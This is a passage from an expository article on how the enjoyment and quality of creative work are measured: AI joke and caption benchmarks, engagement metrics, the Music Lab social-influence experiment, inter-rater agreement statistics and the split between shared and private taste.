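The experts, who included cartoonists and editors, judged only 50 cartoons, so their figures are less certain than the models'. Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest, did best among them.

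GPT-4o's score improved mainly through training. Zhou and colleagues first told it to judge like a lawyer, a literature student or Mankoff himself, and the most successful of these roles raised its score by only three points. They then trained it on 5,580 pairs from other cartoons, which taught it what this crowd tends to prefer. Explanations of the jokes weren't enough for it to match the crowd's choices reliably. A humour expert judged that o1-preview, another OpenAI model, explained captions well more than 85% of the time, but GPT-4o still agreed with the crowd on only 76% of easy pairs when given those explanations. A high score on this test is therefore evidence that a model can predict this crowd's preferences, and a different audience might need different training.

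An expert can score poorly when a crowd's rankings determine the correct answers. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) tested a professional who scored 100% on pairs drawn from the contest's finalists. On the crowd-ranked pairs, the same expert scored 60% on the easy version and 40% on the hard one, while OpenAI's o3 scored 69% and 55%. One person's results can't establish much about experts, and Zhou's experts did better. But 40% is below the 50% expected from guessing, and a poor sense of humour is an unlikely explanation given the expert's perfect score on the finalists.

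### How funny AI jokes are

Writing a joke is a different skill from picking one, and ratings of AI-written jokes depend heavily on the judges. When Zhang and colleagues compared captions by Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, with top human ones, crowd workers preferred Claude's about 35% of the time, and one expert preferred them 1.6% of the time. In *The Roast of GPT4o*, Lemmens, Genette and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate insults from televised celebrity roasts and insults written by GPT-4o, without telling them which were which, and found no significant difference in the ratings.

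The broadest recent comparison is MWAHAHA, a 2026 competition described in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-seven teams entered systems that wrote jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, or captions for animated images. To stop models from repeating old jokes, the organisers made them use unusual pairs of words or recent headlines. Judges compared the jokes in pairs, and anyone could be a judge through the *MWAHAHA Competition* website.

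The organisers also entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt, as a baseline, and it tied for first place in every part of the competition. Most of the elaborate systems, which wrote many jokes and then chose among them, beat it by less than the uncertainty in their ratings. This could mean that the extra steps added little, or that there were too few votes to detect what they added. The Elo ranking also only compares the systems with each other, so it doesn't show whether people found any of the jokes funny. One of the teams argued, in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), that no universal definition of funniness is likely to be much use for training models, and treated choosing a joke as learning an audience's preferences.

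Ratings on a fixed scale give some idea of whether jokes are funny. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), 12 people rated AI captions from 1 ("not funny") to 5 ("very funny"). The best method averaged 3.51 on one set of cartoons and 3.38 on another, between "moderately funny" and "funny". These scores can't be compared directly with those of the contest's human captions, whose top ten fell short of "somewhat funny", because the raters and scales were different. The raters also had to give 1 to any caption that didn't fit the cartoon, so a method could raise its average by being relevant more often without being funnier.

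*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) studies *oogiri*, a Japanese game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. Human raters scored AI answers below middling human ones, while models scored them as high as the best human ones or higher. Funniness correlated most strongly with empathy in the human ratings and with novelty in the models' ratings.

A similar gap between people and models appears in Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card they can find. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to pick the funniest of ten cards in each of nearly 5,000 rounds from an online version of the game. The models matched the player's choice 13% to 18% of the time. Guessing would match 10% of the time, and choosing by each card's popularity would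 match 19%. Pairs of models agreed with each other more often, 21% to 45% of the time.

Some of that agreement has little to do with humour. All five models favoured certain positions in the list, such as third or last, and all five chose jokes about bodies more often than people did, though GPT-5.2 only slightly. The low match with players is harder to interpret because the game's records don't show how often two players with the same ten cards would agree. A score of 18% would be very poor if players agreed 90% of the time, but close to the best possible if they agreed only 20% of the time.

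Generalising from one kind of joke to another is risky. In *One Joke to Rule them All?*, Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2026) trained models to detect some kinds of humour and tested them on a new kind. The models got at most 75% right on tests with two possible answers.

### Laughing, finishing, returning and buying

Measuring behaviour avoids some of the problems with questionnaires, because nobody has to describe or remember a feeling. Laughter is the most direct example. *TIC-TALK* (Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues, 2026) ran laughter-detection software over 90 filmed stand-up specials, checking the sound in 0.8-second steps. Personal and bodily subjects got more laughs than geopolitics. Across 24 topics, those where comedians moved less also got more laughs (correlation -0.75), which fits the idea that comedians stand still before a punchline. The audience is therefore responding to the whole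 performance, not just the words. Laughter is also contagious, and most people who enjoy a cartoon caption at home don't make a sound.

Streaming services and publishers have more ordinary records, and each kind has its own weakness:

- Finishing a story is decent evidence that it held someone's attention. But short works are easier to finish, and some people finish every book they start.
- Watch time counts a film that plays while the viewer cooks dinner the same as one that the viewer can't look away from.
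- Returning for another episode is better evidence of enjoyment, though it favours series over stories that are complete in themselves. A good murder mystery may leave no reason to read it again.
- Buying usually happens before the experience. It measures what people expect to enjoy, which depends on the cover, the author's name and the advertising. Buying the sequel is more informative.

Researchers and companies often call these behaviours engagement. The usual justification for relying on it is that people's choices reveal their preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They model a person who has both impulsive preferences, which respond to whatever comes next, and reflective ones, which take into account other uses of the time. After each item, the person may continue on impulse, and decides reflectively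 only when the impulse is absent.

A simplified example shows how this affects watch time. Suppose a man opens a video app to see one clip, which he would value on reflection at 3 units. Each further clip is worth 1 unit to him, and he values the time each clip takes at 2. He gains 1 unit from the first clip and loses 1 on each clip after that, so he ought to stop after the first. But after every clip he has a probability p of watching another on impulse, so on average he will watch p/(1 - p) extra clips.

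If p is 0.5, he watches one extra clip and breaks even. If p is 0.9, he watches nine extra clips and ends up 8 units worse off. If every clip on a second app is worth 3 units and he deliberately watches ten, he ends up 10 units better off. The second company records ten clips, the same number the first company records when p is 0.9.

More watching can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on what caused it. If the company makes better clips, the man watches more and is glad he did, but if it adds autoplay, he may watch more and regret it. The model also explains why someone might delete an app full of clips they like, because they know they won't stop at one.

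The model treats the reflective preference as the person's real interest, which is open to dispute. The man may have enjoyed all ten clips on the first app and only later felt that he should have gone to bed. In that case, watch time tracked his enjoyment quite well, but not whether the evening was worth it. If he was bored by the fourth clip but kept swiping, watch time measured neither well. The company can't use its records to tell these cases apart, but it could ask him the next morning. Whether he renews a subscription is also useful evidence because he has time to think about it, although some people renew because they forgot to cancel.

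### The Music Lab experiment

Popularity adds another problem, because people notice what others choose. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much this matters in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands.

Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. If popularity depended only on a song's appeal, the songs should have ranked about the same in all eight worlds.

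They didn't. A song called "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th among visitors who couldn't see any download counts. In one of the eight worlds it came first, and in another it came 40th. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see the counts, and both effects grew when the site listed songs in order of popularity. Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the songs in between. ("Best" here means most downloaded by people choosing independently.)

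In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For many songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs gradually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

Music charts record only one of the ways a year could have gone. A number-one song is probably not terrible, but it might have come 20th if a few early listeners had chosen differently, and nobody can rerun the year to find out. The same goes for an AI-generated song with ten million plays. As a remedy, Music Lab suggests collecting people's choices before they see anyone else's. Arenas do something similar by hiding which model made each work, so voters can't simply favour the model at the top of the leaderboard. But independent choices don't capture the extra enjoyment some people get from a song because their friends are singing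 it.

### Enjoyment and polish in music and video

Enjoyment of generated music and video is also easy to confuse with technical polish. Early systems made hissing audio and people with too many fingers, so developers had good reason to ask raters about defects. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu et al., 2025) collected judgements of generated videos on visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched the request. A video could do well on all three and still be dull, because none of them measures whether the viewer enjoyed it.

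In *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (Tjandra et al., 2025), raters give audio one mark for production quality, which covers technical matters such as clarity and fidelity, and another for content enjoyment, which covers emotional impact, artistic skill and the listener's own experience. A scratchy blues recording from the 1930s can then score low on production and high on enjoyment, while a bank's hold music might do the reverse. Even with separate marks, a listener annoyed by hiss may give the tune a lower enjoyment mark. Researchers could check for this by playing the same performance to different groups at two levels of sound quality and comparing their enjoyment marks.

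## How far judges agree

The Cards Against Humanity results were hard to interpret because the game's records don't show how often two players with the same cards would agree. The same problem affects every benchmark that uses human judgements as its ground truth. If people rarely agree with one another, a model's disagreement with one of them may not be an error, and a ranking based on a few raters may change if those raters are replaced.

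### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two judges gave the same answer. This can be misleading, because some of that agreement is luck. Suppose two magazine editors read the same 100 stories and each votes to publish or reject them:

| | Second editor publishes | Second editor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First editor publishes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
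| First editor rejects | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two editors agree on 80 stories, but they would often agree by chance because each rejects 80% of submissions. If each picked at random which 80% to reject, both would reject a story 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would publish it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

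kappa = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)

The editors' kappa is (0.80 - 0.68) / (1 - 0.68) = 0.375, which is a little over a third of the way from the agreement expected by chance (0) to perfect agreement (1).

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the editors had published the same 40 stories, rejected the same 40 and split on 20, they would still agree 80% of the time, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. Kappas from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable. Researchers often label them using a 1977 scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial", but those cut-offs are conventions.

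Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges who sort things into categories, and a version by Joseph Fleiss allows for more judges. Krippendorff's alpha compares the judges' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, even if each has read only some of the stories. It can also take account of the size of a disagreement, so that scores of 4 and 5 for the same story count as a much smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

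Kendall's W measures how similar several judges' rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends only on the order of the stories, so a strict reader and a generous reader who rank them the same way have a W of 1. It doesn't correct for chance, so five people who ranked stories at random would have an average W of 0.2.

In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a study of tension in stories, five people rated six stories from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by W, was 0.66, which means the rankings of a typical pair of raters had a correlation of about 0.58. The average kappa between pairs, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.65. The paper also reports a much higher alpha of 0.93, but notes that alpha rises when the stories differ widely, and the researchers had deliberately picked six that covered the whole range. Most people can agree that a gripping story has more tension than an inert one. The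 same five raters would probably agree less about six fairly gripping stories, which is closer to the situation at the top of a leaderboard.

### Three different questions

Reliability can mean at least three things: that a judge agrees with other judges, that a judge gives the same answer when asked again later, or that a panel's average would stay about the same with different members. Judgments can be reliable in one sense but not another. A film critic who always prefers the shorter film is self-consistent but may agree with nobody. Two people with identical tastes will sometimes disagree if their answers vary from day to day. The average of 50 people can be very stable even if they often disagree with each other.

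The first and third questions are easy to confuse, but the same study can produce a low number for one and a high number for the other. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, Li, Nayak and Coler (2026) had 66 people rate how sarcastic computer-generated speech sounded. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. It was 0.15 for a single listener and 0.92 for the panel average. The high figure for the average does not mean that the listeners all heard much the same thing.

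### Why averages are more reliable than judges

The link between those two numbers is the Spearman-Brown formula. Suppose each rating has a part that all the judges share and a part that is peculiar to that judge on that occasion. Let r be the proportion of the variation that comes from the shared part, which is also the correlation to expect between two judges. When k judges' ratings are averaged, the shared part stays the same, but the peculiar parts point in different directions and partly cancel, so their variation falls from 1 - r to (1 - r)/k. The reliability of the average is the shared variation divided by the total:

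r / (r + (1 - r)/k) = k r / (1 + (k - 1) r)

The reliability of a panel's average score is its expected correlation with the average from another panel of the same size, drawn from the same kind of people. For k judges, it is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between two judges' scores. If r is 0.25, the reliability is 0.75/1.5 = 0.50 for three judges and 2.5/3.25 = 0.77 for ten.

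Correlations are hard to picture, so the last column of this table converts each one into the chance that two panels would prefer the same story when shown two at random. This is closer to an arena vote, and it assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Judges on each panel | Reliability | Both panels prefer the same story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 78% |
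| 27 | 0.90 | 86% |

Two individual judges agree only 58% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin, but two panels of 27 agree 86% of the time. The panels do better because averaging has removed most of what made the judges different from one another. The average is therefore much better at predicting another average than at predicting a person. Even if the panel were infinitely large, a single judge would share its preference only 67% of the time. A leaderboard could be very stable and still give a particular reader the wrong advice on one pair of stories in three. (The formula works the same way whether the peculiar part is private taste or plain carelessness.)

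Li and colleagues' figures fit the formula, which gives a reliability of 0.92 for 66 listeners when that of a single listener is 0.15. But each listener heard only 24 of the 192 clips, so only about eight people rated each clip, and for eight listeners the formula gives 0.59. The 0.92 presumably applies to the average ratings of the eight ways of speaking the study compared, such as fast, flat and loud, because all 66 people contributed to those. Ratings of how natural the speech sounded were less reliable, at 0.04 for one listener and 0.76 for the panel.

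The formula also assumes that the judges work independently. If ten people discuss a story before marking it, one persuasive member can sway all the marks, and the panel's judgment may be little more reliable than that one person's.

### Experts without a rubric

Psychologists who study creativity have relied on panels of judges for decades. In 1982 Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique, which Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, describe as a "gold standard" for measuring creativity in research. The researcher asks people to make the same kind of thing, such as a collage or a short poem, then gives the results to several judges who know the field. The judges work alone and get no rubric or training, so each uses their own idea of what is creative. They rate the works against one another, not against the best work ever made. If the judges agree well enough, the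 researcher averages their ratings.

Relative rating makes sense for schoolchildren's poems, which would all score 1 out of 10 if they were compared with Milton's. But a relative score, much like an Elo rating, has no meaning outside its own set of works. The lack of a rubric makes agreement more informative, since judges trained to follow written rules may agree only because they learned the rules. If untrained judges who have never met agree, they must have had something in common beforehand.

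Studies that use expert judges often report high reliabilities. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists two examples. In one, 13 experts rated the creativity of students' writing, and the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.66 to 0.79. In the other, ten poets rated 205 poems, with a reliability of 0.83. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first describes pairs of judges and the second describes the whole panel. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ten judges with a panel reliability of 0.83 have a single-judge reliability of only about 0.33. The 13 experts agreed far more closely, and their average rating would have a reliability of at least 0.96.

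So a high reliability for the technique doesn't always mean that experts agree closely, and a study with fewer judges might not reproduce it. Cseh and Jeffries note that specific procedural choices also affect reliability. Another choice is who counts as a judge. Jeffries, who tested the technique in graphic design, quotes Amabile's requirement that judges be familiar with the field of the work. That requirement is broad, since a design student and an art director are both familiar with design.

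Amabile also gave agreement a bigger role than most researchers do, by defining a work as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. On that definition, agreement is part of what makes a work creative, as well as a check on the measurement.

### The same wine three times

The consensual technique compares judges with each other, so it doesn't show whether a judge would give the same work the same rating twice. Hodgson (2008) tested this in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*. The study covered between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. They worked in panels of four, and each panel received 30 wines, with three of the glasses poured from the same bottle.

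Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. Differences in taste between people can't explain that spread, because the same judge was scoring the same wine each time. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, which suggests that a competition may be better at weeding out bad wines than at picking the winner.

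Averaging a panel's scores would reduce this inconsistency, but four judges aren't many. If a single wine judge's scores had a reliability of 0.25, the average of four judges' scores would have a reliability of only 0.57.

Literary judges may be less erratic than wine judges. Tasting 30 wines in one sitting tires the palate, and one wine can change how the next one tastes. Readers' consistency is also harder to test, because a reader will recognise a repeated story, while a taster may not recognise a wine from half an hour earlier. A reader who remembers giving a story an 8 may repeat the score to be consistent, which makes the judgement look more stable than it is. A joke may get a lower mark on a second reading only because the surprise has gone, which makes the judgement look less stable. A voting site could roughly estimate how consistent its voters are by showing some of them the same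 pair of works again weeks later, in reverse order, and counting how often they change their choice.

### Plot, voice, suspense, style and irony

Spangher and colleagues collected published figures on human agreement for an experiment on how well language models can convey concepts to each other in words. They started with more than 1,200 criteria that people use to judge jokes, fiction, news pages, academic papers and other writing, and found a relevant study for 716 of them. Of those 716, about half had low agreement (a coefficient below 0.40), and only 5% had a coefficient of 0.80 or higher.

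These totals are a rough guide at best. Many of the studies measured something only loosely related to the criterion, such as how far people agreed about a whole manuscript when the criterion was about one aspect of it. A single study of fiction also accounts for 131 of the 366 low results. The individual figures are more useful, and these are the main ones for fiction and irony:

| What people judged | Who judged | Agreement |
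|---|---|---|
| Plot: coherence | Creative-writing experts | kappa 0.27 |
| Plot: structure, pacing | Creative-writing experts | kappa 0.39 for each |
| Voice | Creative-writing experts | kappa 0.44 |
| Suspense, sentence by sentence | Online workers | alpha 0.52 and 0.57 |
| Style: which excerpt is closer to a given author's | Trained readers | kappa 0.58 and 0.54 |
| | Lay readers | kappa 0.10 and 0.26 |
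| Quality: which excerpt is better written | Trained readers | kappa 0.41 and 0.67 |
| | Lay readers | kappa 0.08 and 0.12 |
| Irony: whether a tweet is sarcastic | Readers | kappa 0.36 to 0.39 |

The figures for plot and voice come from the same study of fiction, in which three experts per story answered yes-or-no questions about 48 stories. The experts agreed more on whether a story's theme was original (kappa 0.66) than on whether its parts held together (0.27). Even these modest kappas may overstate how well experts agree, because many of the cases were easy. A quarter of the stories came from *The New Yorker* and the rest from 2023 chatbots, which wrote much worse fiction. Experts comparing stories by today's leading models would have fewer easy cases.

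The figures for style and quality come from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. The researchers asked 28 readers from creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare excerpts in which a human writer or an AI imitated a well-known author, without telling them which was which. The first kappa in each pair is for models that had only received instructions, and the second is for models that the researchers had trained further on the author's books. Spangher and colleagues list a range of 0.08 to 0.26 for lay readers choosing the better excerpt, but the 0.26 is for style. For quality, the highest kappa among lay readers was 0.12.

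If the two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.08 means that two readers agree 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Yet the lay readers as a group preferred the instructed models' writing to the human writers'. They chose the AI excerpt in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model, and the overall preference is far too consistent to be chance. Even a slight shared preference produces a clear winner over thousands of judgements. It would therefore be accurate to say that readers prefer AI writing overall, but this is nearly useless for predicting what an individual reader prefers.

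In *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation* (Wilmot and Keller, 2020), five online workers read each of 200 stories one sentence at a time and rated the change in suspense after each sentence on a five-point scale. Wilmot and Keller call the resulting alphas of 0.52 and 0.57 "substantial" for such a subjective task, but they reached them partly by replacing workers who had low agreement with the others, read suspiciously fast or wrote poor summaries. It is reasonable to replace someone who spends half a second on each sentence, but replacing people because they disagree is riskier. It can remove careful readers with unusual reactions, and it is bound to raise the reported agreement.

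Agreement on irony varies a lot between studies, and no single figure describes it because the texts, instructions and readers all differed. The figures in the table come from *iSarcasm* (2019), in which three readers labelled each tweet. *Yor-Sarc* (2026) reports a Fleiss kappa of 0.77 for a collection of possibly sarcastic texts in an African language, and cites 0.56 to 0.62 for English. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) reports a Kendall's W of 0.56 for ratings of conversational replies on a six-point scale, but W can't be compared directly with a kappa.

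Comparing two questions about the same texts avoids that difficulty. Spangher and colleagues cite a study in which 20 people rated each of 10,000 short humorous texts. The raters agreed much more about how offensive a text was (alpha of 0.52) than about how funny it was (0.12). Alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, so the average of 20 raters has a reliability of about 0.96 for offensiveness and 0.73 for funniness. A benchmark with 20 raters per joke could therefore rank jokes by offensiveness quite precisely, but its ranking by funniness would be much less precise.

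### How judges can agree and be wrong

Sarcasm is useful for testing validity because somebody knows the answer. *iSarcasm* got its labels for the tweets from the people who wrote them, then compared these with the majority verdict of the three readers:

| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author meant none | 50 | 322 |

The readers' majority matched what the author meant on 383 of the 459 tweets, or 83%. Since most tweets weren't sarcastic, chance would give 66%, and kappa is 0.51. The readers missed 26 of the sarcastic tweets (30%), and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic weren't meant that way. Adding more readers would make the majority more stable, but wouldn't help with a tweet that most people misread. The 76 mismatches are mistakes by the readers if a benchmark is supposed to measure what authors meant, but if it is supposed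 to measure how a tweet comes across, the majority's answer is a good one and the 26 missed tweets failed to convey their authors' sarcasm.

Two sets of judges can also each be reliable without agreeing with each other. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-Omni, a language model that can process sound, rate the sarcasm in their clips six times. The average of its six ratings had a reliability of 0.80, not far below the human panel's 0.92. But the correlation between its ratings and the listeners' was -0.11, not significantly different from zero. The listeners rated loud speech as more sarcastic, while the model gave higher ratings to slow speech.

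A bias that all the judges share is harder to notice because it raises their agreement. Suppose that 10% of the variation in readers' marks comes from how good the stories are, 15% from a general liking for longer stories, and 75% from factors specific to each reader. Any two readers' marks then have a correlation of 0.25, as in the earlier example, and a panel of ten has a reliability of 0.77. But the panel's average has a correlation of only 0.55 with how good the stories are. A larger panel raises this to 0.63 at most, because averaging cancels the individual differences but keeps the shared liking for length. The Spearman-Brown formula can't separate that liking from agreement about quality.

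Under Amabile's definition, a work is creative if suitable judges agree that it is. If the judges all favour long stories, then long stories count as more creative, unless someone can show that the judges aren't suitable. A researcher who thinks the panel is biased therefore needs evidence from outside the panel.

One way to test whether a feature such as style affects judges' scores is to change that feature and leave the rest alone. Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban did this in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, using a task in which people or models think of unusual uses for an ordinary object. Models' answers often get high marks for originality, and the researchers suspected that some of those marks were for style. They reworded the answers of seven models to make them less verbose while keeping the core ideas, then scored both versions with four automated measures. If a score drops when only the wording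 has changed, some of the original score was for the wording. The same test would work on human panels. For instance, one group could judge a full-length story and another the same story with the padding cut.

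## Whether disagreement is error or taste

Two readers can give the same story different marks because they want different things from fiction, or because one of them was tired. The Spearman-Brown formula treats these cases alike, but anyone running a benchmark needs to tell them apart, because clearer instructions and shorter sessions should help a tired reader but won't change what a reader wants from fiction.

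### Splitting a mark into parts

Suppose a reader gives a ghost story 8 out of 10. The reader's average mark is 6, so the story scored 2 points above it, and subtracting the average removes the effect of leniency. Other readers typically put the story 0.5 above their own averages, and that is the shared taste. If this reader could mark the story many times, forgetting it each time, the marks would come out 1.5 above the reader's average. The extra 1.0 is private taste. The last 0.5 is error, meaning whatever made the reader more generous on this occasion than usual:

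mark - judge's average = shared taste + private taste + error

2 = 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5

"Error" covers misclicks and skimming, but also passing moods, so it doesn't always mean that the reader did something wrong.

Nobody can separate shared taste, private taste and error in a single mark. With many marks, researchers can estimate how much each contributes to the variance, the average squared distance of the marks from their mean. If the three are unrelated, their variances add up to the total. Suppose the shares of that total are 0.25 for shared taste, 0.35 for private taste and 0.40 for error.

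Two judges have only shared taste in common, so their marks correlate at 0.25. One judge's earlier and later marks reflect both shared and private taste, so they correlate at 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60. Private taste therefore makes up 0.35/0.60, or 58%, of the judge's stable taste.

Researchers work in the other direction, from the correlations to the shares. The correlation between judges gives the shared part. Subtracting it from the correlation between a judge's two sets of marks gives the private part, and whatever then remains is error. This only works if the same people mark the same works twice, as these three imaginary panels show:

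| Panel | Shared | Private | Error | Correlation between two judges | Correlation of a judge with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Firm private tastes | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| No private taste | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If every judge marks each story once, all three panels show the same level of agreement. Adding judges only makes the estimate of 0.25 more precise.

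### The noise ceiling

The same split limits how well anything can predict an individual's marks. Call the judge's stable taste T and the error E, so that a mark is T + E. Nothing that a predictor could know in advance is related to E, so a prediction f can only track the mark through T, and cov(f, T + E) = cov(f, T). A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. Dividing by sd(f) × sd(T + E) gives

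correlation of f with the mark ≤ sd(T) / sd(T + E) = √0.60 ≈ 0.77

This limit is the noise ceiling. It is lower for a predictor that gives each story one score for everybody, as a leaderboard of stories would. Private tastes for a story average to zero across judges, so such a predictor can track only the shared part, and its ceiling is √0.25 = 0.50. The last column below makes the same conversion to pairs of stories as the previous section.

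| What predicts the judge's mark | Correlation | Picks the story the judge prefers |
|---|---|---|
| One other judge | 0.25 | 58% |
| The average of an unlimited panel | 0.50 | 67% |
| The judge's own earlier mark | 0.60 | 70% |
| Exact knowledge of the judge's taste | 0.77 | 78% |

(The judge's earlier mark does worse than exact knowledge because it contains error of its own.)

With these shares, a model judge that matched individual readers on 67% of pairs would be doing as well as any score that is the same for everyone could, even though it disagreed with them a third of the time. The ceiling also depends on what the model has to predict. If the target is the average mark of 27 judges, which has a reliability of 0.90, the ceiling on the correlation is about 0.95. A developer can therefore truthfully report a correlation above 0.9 with "human ratings" for a model that poorly predicts what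 any one person likes.

### Faces, landscapes and paintings

In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp applied this method to ratings of facial attractiveness. Earlier research had mostly used average ratings, which made facial beauty look like a matter of consensus. According to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024), Hönekopp found that only about half of the stable variance was shared, and that this share depended considerably on how varied the faces were. He called the private share of stable taste the "beholder index", which would be 0.58 in the example above. A second version of the index also counts how leniently each person rates as private taste, because someone who gives every face a low mark may really find faces less attractive.

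The method gives sensible results where people ought to agree. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated strangers' faces twice on several traits. Ratings of gender correlated at 0.79 between raters and 0.87 between the same rater's two ratings, so only about 9% of the stable variance was private. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.62, so about 40% was private.

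Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, compared faces with abstract paintings. They had 95 young women rate 100 men's faces and 100 paintings, then do it again a week later. About half of the women rated by their own taste. With leniency removed, their ratings split like this:

| | Shared | Private | Error | Private share of stable taste |
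|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 50% | 29% | 21% | 36% |
| Abstract paintings | 19% | 55% | 27% | 74% |

The women were nearly as consistent with themselves about paintings as about faces, but they agreed with one another far less about the paintings. Carelessness would have lowered both kinds of agreement, so most of the disagreement about the paintings was a matter of taste.

Leder and colleagues told the other women to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as people in general would. This group's average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 for faces, but only 0.64 for paintings, with the averages of the women who rated by their own taste. People seem to know fairly well which faces are popular but much less well which abstract paintings are, so asking raters to guess what others like is not an easy way to avoid the effects of private taste.

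Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, covered more kinds of picture. They measured agreement as the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. Bruder and colleagues recalculated the results from the published data:

| Pictures of | Agreement with everyone else's average |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
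| Natural landscapes | 0.60 |
| Interiors of buildings | 0.40 |
| Exteriors of buildings | 0.38 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

Squaring these figures gives a rough estimate of the shared variance, about 72% for faces and 10% for artworks. People were similarly consistent with themselves for all five kinds, so again the low agreement about art wasn't due to carelessness. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) reports that agreement followed much the same order when people had to press keys rapidly to keep a picture on the screen. It goes too far in adding that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite, since that would require a negative correlation and the correlation for artworks was 0.31.

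Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because these matter in similar ways to everyone's daily life, while art and architecture don't. Bruder and colleagues tested a similar idea on voices. They predicted that listeners would agree most about lullabies, less about pop and least about opera, but listeners agreed as much about opera as about lullabies, perhaps because half of the 62 listeners liked opera.

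The listeners in that study rated 330 recordings by 22 singers in two sessions about a week apart. Private taste made up 59% to 75% of their stable taste, depending on the style. But the average correlation between a listener's two sets of ratings was only 0.49, so about half of the variance was error. Individual correlations ranged from -0.13 to 0.78. *Beautiful secrets* (2022), which considers using people's taste in pictures as a kind of password, cites a similar spread from another study, with a median of 0.60 and a range from -0.09 to 0.90. The pictures in that study appeared for half a second in one round and ten seconds in the other, which probably lowered the correlations. A median of 0.60 can therefore include some people with firm tastes and others whose ratings are mostly noise.

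These shares also depend on how researchers ask. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that the shared part was larger with yes-or-no answers, and that the private part outweighed the shared part for trustworthiness but not for masculinity. None of these studies used stories, which take longer to rate than pictures and are easier to remember, so it would be a mistake to apply the 74% for abstract paintings to fiction.

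### Taste that can be predicted

Only a second rating of the same work by the same person can completely separate private taste from error, but single ratings can reveal part of that taste. Someone who likes nine abstract paintings more than most people do will probably like the tenth more too. Random error doesn't produce such patterns, so if a person's ratings of some works improve predictions of their ratings of others, the improvement must come from stable differences between people.

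*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) used ten public collections of ratings by about 20,000 people. A model trained on most of the raters used 10 to 20 judgements by a new person to predict that person's other judgements. In a collection of 11,723 artworks, predictions that were the same for everyone had a correlation of about 0.43 with individual ratings. Using 100 of the person's own ratings raised this to about 0.58. The variance explained rose from roughly 19% to 33%, so at least 14% of the variance was private taste. The true share could be much larger, because the method misses any preference that doesn't follow a pattern the model can learn.

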